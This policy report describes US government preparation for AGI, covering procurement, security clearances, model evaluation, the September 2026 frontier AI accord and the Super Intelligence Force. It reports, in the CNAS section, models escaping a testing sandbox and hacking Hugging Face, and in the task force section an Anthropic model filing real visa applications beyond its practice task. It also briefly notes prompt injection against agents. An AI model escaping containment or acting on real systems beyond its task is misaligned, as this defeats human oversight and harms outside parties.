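# How governments prepare for artificial general intelligence: procurement, security, evaluation and defence planning

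## What it means to prepare a government for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Before such systems arrive, a government that wants to use them, or to guard against someone else's use of them, needs contracts to buy them, staff with security clearances, laboratories that can test them, and military plans that take them into account. This preparation depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, skills, equipment and legal powers. In the United States, a defence act of December 2025 and two presidential directives of June 2026 started much of this work.

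### Definitions of AGI

Military use was part of the idea of AGI early on. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) compares older definitions and quotes one under which AGI would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition also required a system to rival the human brain in complexity. The paper rejects this requirement because the neural networks behind today's language models succeed without learning the way people do. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001.

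Current definitions of AGI differ mainly in whom the machine has to match. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, an article in The Decoder, describes Legg's "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as the standard and measures a system against a psychological theory that divides intelligence into separate abilities. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a much higher bar in a November 2024 report. According to MeriTalk, the commission described systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", and its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire them.

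Even one person's definition of AGI can change. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of subtly redefining the term when Legg spoke of beating typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The two had publicly discussed a different standard the year before. Other disputes remain whichever human standard is chosen. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists three: whether AGI needs a body, whether it must learn from as few examples as people do, and whether replacing paid workers is the right criterion.

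These differences matter more in a law or contract than in philosophy, because a law or contract attaches consequences to the word, such as a duty to report or a right to stop paying. An official must be able to decide on a given day whether the condition holds. The commission's wording would fail here, since a company could always avoid a duty by pointing to one task its model did badly. A 2025 Senate bill on a Pentagon AGI committee, available on Bill Sponsor, has the opposite weakness, because it defines AGI by what systems have "the potential" to do, which is very hard to disprove.

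The most usable version comes from a survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It counts a system as AGI if anyone can buy it and if it meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
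- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the bar does not rise as people work with AI. It still leaves room for argument, because the forecasters had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A footnote to the same survey also describes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

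Legg instead proposes a two-stage test for minimal AGI. A system first has to pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then search for weak points, and the system qualifies if they find none after months of trying. A government could write this test into a contract only if the developer agreed to full access, and the developer might well have a newer model by the time the search ended.

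So far the US government has found it easier to test for something narrower than general intelligence. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It set up classified tests of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, and voluntary government access to them before release. A model falls into the order's key category, "covered frontier model", if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, judges that its cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. An official can apply that test without any theory of general intelligence, but only a small group with security clearance can check the result.

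### The official name "Super Intelligence"

A US executive order adds to the confusion by telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, shows from the text that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. The new term therefore has the same scope as the old one and covers even an ordinary spam filter.

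As Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, the phrase already had a technical meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in that older sense (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If the word were read as the order uses it, the ban would also cover spam filters.

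The order changes less than its language suggests. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The firm warns that federal terminology may drift away from industry standards and state law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in statute.

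Meanwhile, usage is mixed. Giella found a State Department page that calls an initiative the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. A supplier could easily hold an old federal contract for AI, bid for a new one for SI and sell the same product to California as AI. In October, Trump put a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In its name, too, "Super Intelligence" means AI, so the name alone does not signal a concern with machines beyond human ability.

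### Four areas of preparation

The work falls into four areas. Procurement means buying AI, which includes settling what the government may do with a model and who may inspect it. Security covers clearing people to see classified information, which requires a background investigation, and protecting secrets. The most important secrets are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it fails. Defence planning means working out what armed forces should expect from their own AI and their rivals'.

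The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 touches on procurement, security, evaluation and defence planning. Congress passes such an act each year to set policy for the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which official documents have called the Department of War since 2025), and this one became law on 18 December 2025. LawAI, which analyses AI law, lists physical and cyber security requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys among the act's notable provisions. Lawfare adds that the act directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 creates a team to build an assessment framework for the whole department, and section 1534 creates a task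 force to provide "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments. Section 1535 sets up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced systems, including AGI.

A single job shows how much procurement, security, evaluation and defence planning depend on one another. Suppose an official asks an evaluator whether a new model could help an attacker break into military networks.

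The evaluator needs qualified staff, suitable computers and access to the model, and each is of little use without the others. The staff must understand both AI and network attacks, and they need clearances because the relevant weaknesses and thresholds are secret. Their computers must be powerful enough to run the tests and secure enough to hold the results. The computers also need a formal security approval, an "authority to operate", before the staff can use them and before a model running on them can legally be given classified material. These approvals are slow enough that the sandbox task force has a duty to streamline them, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. The evaluator gets access to the model through a contract or a voluntary agreement with the developer. If the developer hands over the weights, the government must guard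 them.

A buyer who cannot test a model has to take the seller's word for what it can do. Defence planners need test results to know which abilities they can count on, and testers need planners to tell them which abilities matter. Section 1533 partly addresses these needs by putting performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements into one framework for developing and buying AI. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would go further by having the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect model weights from hostile states, and having its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer set up a cell to track China's progress towards AGI.

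Responsibility for this work is divided among several bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, while the NSA's director decides which of them count as covered frontier models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the section 1533 team. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, governs AI in the military, the intelligence services and other national security agencies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests and researches frontier models.

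### Why the work has to start early

Governments have long lead times, meaning that a long time passes between deciding to build a capability and being able to use it. Many of the steps in between cannot overlap. New employees wait for background investigations, and agencies usually wait for the annual budget to get money. A large contract goes through a solicitation, competing bids and sometimes a legal challenge from a losing bidder. A building for classified work must be constructed and then inspected before anyone may bring classified material into it.

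The deadlines for the assessment team give an idea of the pace. Congress required the team in December 2025 and gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to establish it and until June 2027 to finish its framework, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* records that the assessment of major AI systems is due by 2028. The actual dates may be later.

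Models change faster than that. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

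A plan therefore works only if its slowest chain of steps ends before the capability arrives. Suppose clearing the testers takes *a* months, getting their computers built and approved takes *b*, and agreeing access to the model takes *c*. If all three can run side by side, testing starts when the longest is finished, and speeding up the other two doesn't help. If nobody can order the computers until the access agreement is signed, *b* and *c* form one chain and their times add up. Either way, the time until testing starts has to be less than *T*, the time until the capability exists. Agencies also need time to adapt after they buy a system. Drawing on research into digital government, Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that agencies benefit from AI only once they have changed their routines, structures and data practices.

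Xavier borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: a government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The proposed solution is to set triggers in advance, so that stricter controls begin once a model shows a certain ability, and to review them regularly. This seems right for rules, but it helps less with clearances and secure buildings, because a building that takes two years to finish after the trigger is met will be ready too late. Governments should start on these first, since they take a long time to prepare and would be useful for testing almost any advanced model, and choose the particular tests later.

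### Forecasts

Estimates of how long *T* is vary widely, partly because forecasters are estimating different things. In the interview that The Decoder covers, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, now expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

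The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for its 90th-percentile definition of AGI. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, and the median forecaster in each group put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the experts' medians, a rough way to combine them, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

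Different definitions explain only part of the gap between Legg and the panel. Legg's full AGI is at least as demanding as the panel's version, yet Legg's dates would put it in the early 2030s, so they also disagree about the speed of progress. There is no obvious way to settle that disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

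An ability well short of AGI may matter sooner for planning. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the group's three forecasters gives this a 60% chance of happening by January 2030, assuming that only technical limits slow progress. A government worried about cyberattacks should probably base its *T* on a milestone like this, while someone planning the future size of the civil service has more reason to look at the panel's milestone. On the experts' figures, a plan ready only in 2039 would still have about a four in five chance of being in time for the panel's AGI. By Legg's estimate, a plan ready in 2028 would have only about an even chance of being in time for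 minimal AGI.

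## The US national plan, from the 2025 Action Plan to the Super Intelligence Force

In July 2025 the White House published a national AI plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Much of it concerns private industry, but it also lists actions for federal agencies on adopting, testing and securing AI. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI.

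### The AI Action Plan

The plan's main promises on government readiness, with the agencies it put in charge, were these:

| Area | Promise | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Give staff access to frontier language models, with training, wherever their work could benefit; build a shared "toolbox" for buying AI | General Services Administration, for the toolbox |
| Evaluation | Test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers | CAISI |
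| Security | Write technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Incident response | Create a centre for sharing information about AI threats; add AI to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents | Department of Homeland Security, for the centre |

The plan made agencies responsible for most of its promises but set almost no deadlines. It also could not supply new money, which only Congress can appropriate, so an agency could be given a task without getting more staff to do it.

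The plan gave CAISI a central part in evaluation, but eight months later CAISI still had neither statutory authorisation nor appropriate funding, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats also lacked both. Some firmer commitments came after the plan, in the defence act of December 2025 and Executive Order 14409.

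### The CNAS assessment

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, assessed the plan four months after its release. Its report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), credits the plan with an ambitious foundation but calls it "a high-level blueprint" that has gaps in coverage and leaves open how agencies would carry it out and under what authority.

The study divides preparedness into three capacities. Situational awareness is knowing what new models can do and what that means for national security. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk appears, and incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong. Each should help the others. Officials who understand a model can write narrower rules for it, and they can learn from incidents which rules to change.

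CNAS judged US preparedness insufficient. A few companies held most of the technical expertise, and their voluntary commitments to share information with the government had already run into difficulties. CNAS expected the commitments to weaken as transparency became more expensive for the companies. The companies also could not manage the risks alone, because they lacked both national security expertise and a commercial reason to put the national interest first.

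CNAS's main remedy is a stronger CAISI. It would make CAISI the government's centre of technical expertise and evaluation, put it in charge of coordinating other agencies on AI risks, and fund it well enough to do both. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would work with CAISI on a fallback plan to require information sharing and tests for dangerous capabilities if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

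Officials would find it hard to know when that point has come, because they can't easily tell what a company has chosen not to share. The study also proposes stronger legal protection for AI whistleblowers, which would help because employees could then report what their employer had withheld.

CNAS also proposed:

- a national security working group on AI, led jointly by the science office and the National Security Council, with regular reports to Congress;
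- contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, so that the government could act faster;
- regular exercises in which agencies, companies and nonprofit organisations rehearse an incident, and a formal review after each real one.

The study argues that readiness protects innovation, because one disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. It does not call for heavy regulation, but it rejects waiting for full evidence, because safeguards take time to put in place.

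Events soon supported the emphasis on incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS describes as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their isolated testing environment. The models got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball credits the hack with setting off the safety push that led to the September accord.

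### The America First Policy Institute's agenda

In a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood worries instead that the government is too slow to use AI. The brief covers talent, adoption and foresight, and is most specific on talent.

Federal pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting technical AI staff. The general pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and even with bonuses an employee could normally earn no more than $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earned over $500,000. An authority that runs through 2028 already lets agencies skip most of the usual hiring procedure for technical AI jobs, so, as Mahmood points out, selecting candidates is easier than attracting them. Many candidates would also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

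The brief builds on the US Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025. The programme places cohorts of 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years, and drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Agencies have to pay the fellows' salaries, so Mahmood suggests that Congress appropriate $50 million to cover a third of the cost. That is $50,000 per fellow, which implies a salary of about $150,000. This salary is below the existing pay cap, so the subsidy would make fellows cheaper for agencies without making the job much more attractive to someone at a leading AI company.

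A proposed "Tech Force Reserve" would address that problem more directly. Reservists would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Mahmood would start with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon, covering pay and security clearances. This would create a conflict of interest, since a reservist might help an agency choose between an employer's model and a rival's. The government would need strict rules about which work reservists could do.

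According to the brief, slow procurement, a shortage of computers approved for classified work and missing security guidance are holding back AI adoption. Some agencies have delayed or dropped AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because they lack an authoritative framework for using them safely. An attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that it reads. Mahmood wants NIST to publish tiered guidance, with lighter protections for routine office work than for intelligence or defence.

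"Foresight" in the brief means assigning staff to track where AI is heading. Mahmood argues that a small office monitoring the growth of computing could have predicted the industry's electricity shortage years earlier, which would have let the government loosen energy rules sooner.

CNAS and the institute start from different positions, but both say that the government has less expertise than industry, and both want CAISI to have more money and more influence over other agencies. Mahmood adds that CAISI needs to be established in law, partly so that a future administration cannot easily change its mission.

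CNAS and Mahmood differ on what the expertise is for. CNAS wants it mainly to detect and contain dangers, and would prepare mandatory testing in case companies stop cooperating. Mahmood would also use foresight to find rules to remove, and would close the knowledge gap mainly by hiring people who have worked in industry. The two approaches could be combined, but new staff would still need access to the models, which hiring alone does not provide.

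### The accord of September 2026

The accord's official title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In practice each company promised to:

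1. adopt "robust internal controls" over its models, including controls to prevent them from hacking or entering systems they should not;
2. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well they behave as intended, and give the staff responsible enough power to act;
3. have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work;
4. set up a committee of its board of directors to evaluate what the internal and external auditors report.

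Most of the checking therefore happens inside the company. Its own staff monitor the models, its directors read the reports, and it hires the auditor. Duball reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). None of the four steps gives one company a view of another's models, so it is hard to see how they would do this.

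The accord leaves room for binding rules over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". They also note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously committed to them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

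Trump had suggested on the day of the accord that about ten people would oversee the enterprise. The task force announced on 4 October has four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

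The membership makes some sense for the work described so far. Kupor's agency runs the Tech Force and can approve higher pay for technical staff, and Michael's office deals with military research. But the Super Intelligence Force differs from the working group that CNAS proposed. Neither the science office nor the National Security Council leads it, and CAISI is not among its leaders. It reports to the White House, without the regular report to Congress that CNAS wanted.

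The Force's first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filled that out instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

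The Force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover three areas:

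- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability".

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. A day later, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices, also voluntary, for preparing for and responding to incidents.

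By November the Force had changed its approach to companies that report incidents. In October the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), and the FTC hinted at legal action over unsafe products. At a closed meeting on 12 November, however, officials of the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. They argued that the thresholds for acting on cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. This account of the meeting comes from an anonymous official cited by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), so the exact terms remain uncertain.

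The most concrete result came on 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed dates for the accord's four goals, with no penalty for missing them. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

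The order of these dates is odd, because companies that keep to it will hire their auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor might use the time to help improve the standards, but a company could also write its standards to suit what its auditor has already agreed to examine.

### Arguments over light coordination

Supporters of this approach can point to its speed. The companies had tasks with set dates nine weeks after signing the accord, whereas Congress gave the Pentagon six months just to set up its assessment team. Legislation looks unlikely to come soon in any case. Trump opposes a federal AI law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". However, modest promises are easier to agree on quickly, particularly when companies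 have already partly kept them.

Another argument is that the government needs the companies to volunteer what they know about their models, because they know them best. Anthropic reported the visa applications before Michael had designed any process for such reports. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

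Critics doubt that cooperation will last when it becomes a burden. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and warned that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Both spoke to Rugaber and colleagues when the accord was new. Another complaint at the time was that the accord's language was vague. The dates agreed in December partly address that complaint, but they don't give anyone the power to enforce the accord.

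One reply is that existing law already does this. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. That argument weakened in November, when the Force asked regulators to hold back. Holding back is reasonable when a company honestly reports an accident, because companies that expect a penalty have a reason to stay quiet. It would be much harder to defend if it also protected companies that had ignored warnings. In the meantime, private lawsuits put some pressure on developers, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

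The other reply is that the accord is only a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said so after the signing, and the text mentions future laws. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from finance because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers have such an organisation, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. But it operates under a federal statute, and the commission supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could punish companies only if they agreed to it.

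The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Reports of its launch mention no separate budget, and its four leaders all have other full-time posts. A group that mainly coordinates may still work under these limits, since its leaders can use the powers and staff of their own agencies. The limits matter more where only Congress can act, as with renewing the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law was close to expiring in November, when the Force met and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

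Informal coordination can also make it unclear who is in charge. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently had officials at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, report informally to one of its offices. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. Reporting directly to the White House may help testers get a quick decision about a dangerous model, but it may also make them reluctant to report an unwelcome result. A statute of the kind Mahmood wants could set limits on such arrangements.

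Light coordination seems well suited to incident warnings and first drafts of standards, where a few weeks matter and the companies have much of the information. It is a poor way to get testers, clearances and secure computers. These take the longest to obtain and need appropriations from Congress, which the six companies' promises can't replace.

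## How the US government buys frontier models

Private companies build almost all frontier models, so federal agencies normally have to buy access to them. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, and go through six steps: stating the need, competition, the contract, security authorisation, use and replacement. In June 2026 Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to bring in new models faster. Audits and academic studies have found long delays in federal purchasing, but they have also found agencies that bought quickly and then had no right to make the vendor test the product.

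### The steps of a purchase

An agency that wants a language model to help its staff summarise case files must first describe the need and find the money. Federal budgeting begins about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's study of civilian agencies. Officials must therefore guess what models will be able to do, and what they will cost, long before they can spend anything.

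The agency then chooses a supplier. It can invite bids for a new contract or order from an existing one, such as the catalogue of approved vendors and agreed prices run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. Ordering from the catalogue is faster but gives the agency less control over the terms. Some agencies can also sign an "other transaction agreement", which is mostly exempt from the usual regulation. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed these agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, warns in its audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency.

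The contract specifies the price, who owns the data, what testing the vendor must allow and whether newer versions are included. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because internal approval can take up to a year.

Even then, staff can't use the model until an official grants an authority to operate, based on a security assessment at one point in time. If the model runs in the cloud, the vendor may also need approval from FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. FedRAMP has traditionally required vendors to submit one large package of evidence at the start. Brookings notes that a major change to an authorised system typically triggers a new assessment, which is awkward for frontier models because vendors replace them often.

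Once staff are using the model, the agency has to keep checking it, because its accuracy can fall as the work changes, a problem called model drift. If the agency wants to survey the public about the service, getting approval for the questionnaire can take six to nine months. When the agency switches to another model, it needs its data back in a form the new vendor can use, sometimes quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

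A model can go out of date while the agency is awarding the contract and while security officials are assessing the model. If the award takes 24 months and the authorisation six, an agency that picks a particular model at the outset will start using it when it is at least 30 months old. If the contract instead entitles the agency to the vendor's newest version, only the six months of authorisation add to the model's age.

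GAO cites an estimate from Stanford researchers that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, new models would be trained with about 2.3 times as much computing power as an agency's model after six months, and about 64 times as much after thirty months. Computing power is a rough guide to ability, but the comparison shows why many officials prefer to buy AI as a service. Most of the contracts GAO studied in depth were for services.

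Delays also occur when the buyer already has a system in place. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In June, OpenAI expected to launch ChatGPT there in July (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay was only a month or two, but a developer can release a newer model in that time.

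### NSPM-11 and the October deadline

Trump's order to buy faster is part of NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that he signed on 5 June 2026. It replaced a memorandum that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".
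- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons.
- Assurance: they should test systems for reliability and control, and make sure that no company can disable or change a model without the government's approval.
- Accountability: their use of AI must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for this.

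The memorandum does not rank the pillars, so an agency whose newest model has not finished testing must decide whether adoption or assurance comes first. Small Wars Journal (2026), a military affairs publication, described this as the central tension and reads NSPM-11 as assuming that speed and safety can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates".

The procurement order gave the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and agencies with intelligence branches 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to review and update their processes so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Using several vendors also reduces the risk of depending on one. The memorandum accuses earlier administrations of allowing such dependence.

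Agencies had the same deadline for other tasks, including a training curriculum, shared exchanges of data and models, a joint strategy for managing AI risks, first steps towards a reserve of outside experts, and standard testing methods. They also had to develop security partnerships with willing companies by then, which may include help with vetting staff. They had only until 3 September to produce a policy on AI in national security systems, a plan for secure computing facilities, a classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum provides no money for this work, which depends on what Congress appropriates.

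Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies met the October deadline. The order does not require agencies to publish their updated processes, and it sets no maximum delay between a model's public release and its availability to agencies. A target such as 60 days would have been much easier to check.

The Pentagon's public announcements cover parts of the order. The August additions to GenAI.mil gave staff models from three competing companies, a month before the deadline. Project Gatekeeper, an Army programme to speed up the security accreditation of vendors' software, went live on 23 October, 20 days after the deadline. The Army plans to add frontier models that will do some of the security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). This could shorten one of the steps that make government AI out of date, but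 the Army would first have to show that the models catch the problems that human assessors do.

Also that October, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported a memo telling the department's acquisition leaders how to support Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in model outputs. The guidance fits the accountability pillar, which bars ideological bias, but it gives contracting officers one more thing to check and does not obviously speed up purchases.

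A June 2022 Pentagon strategy called for a toolkit with standard contract language for AI, including clauses on testing and data rights. According to GAO, the department was still developing the toolkit in September 2025, more than three years later. Given that record, a full overhaul of procurement in 120 days would have been difficult.

### Rules and shared contracts for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies follow two memos that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights or safety. Agencies must report how they test and monitor these systems and how people can appeal decisions.

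M-25-22, the memo on buying AI, says agencies should bring together experts in technology, law, privacy and security before a purchase, and write contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor. They should also get the authority to operate before deployment, but GAO lists testing a product before the award as something agencies are "encouraged" to do. For agencies that run independent tests, the memo says to use data that resemble real use and that the vendor cannot see, since the vendor could otherwise tune its product to pass.

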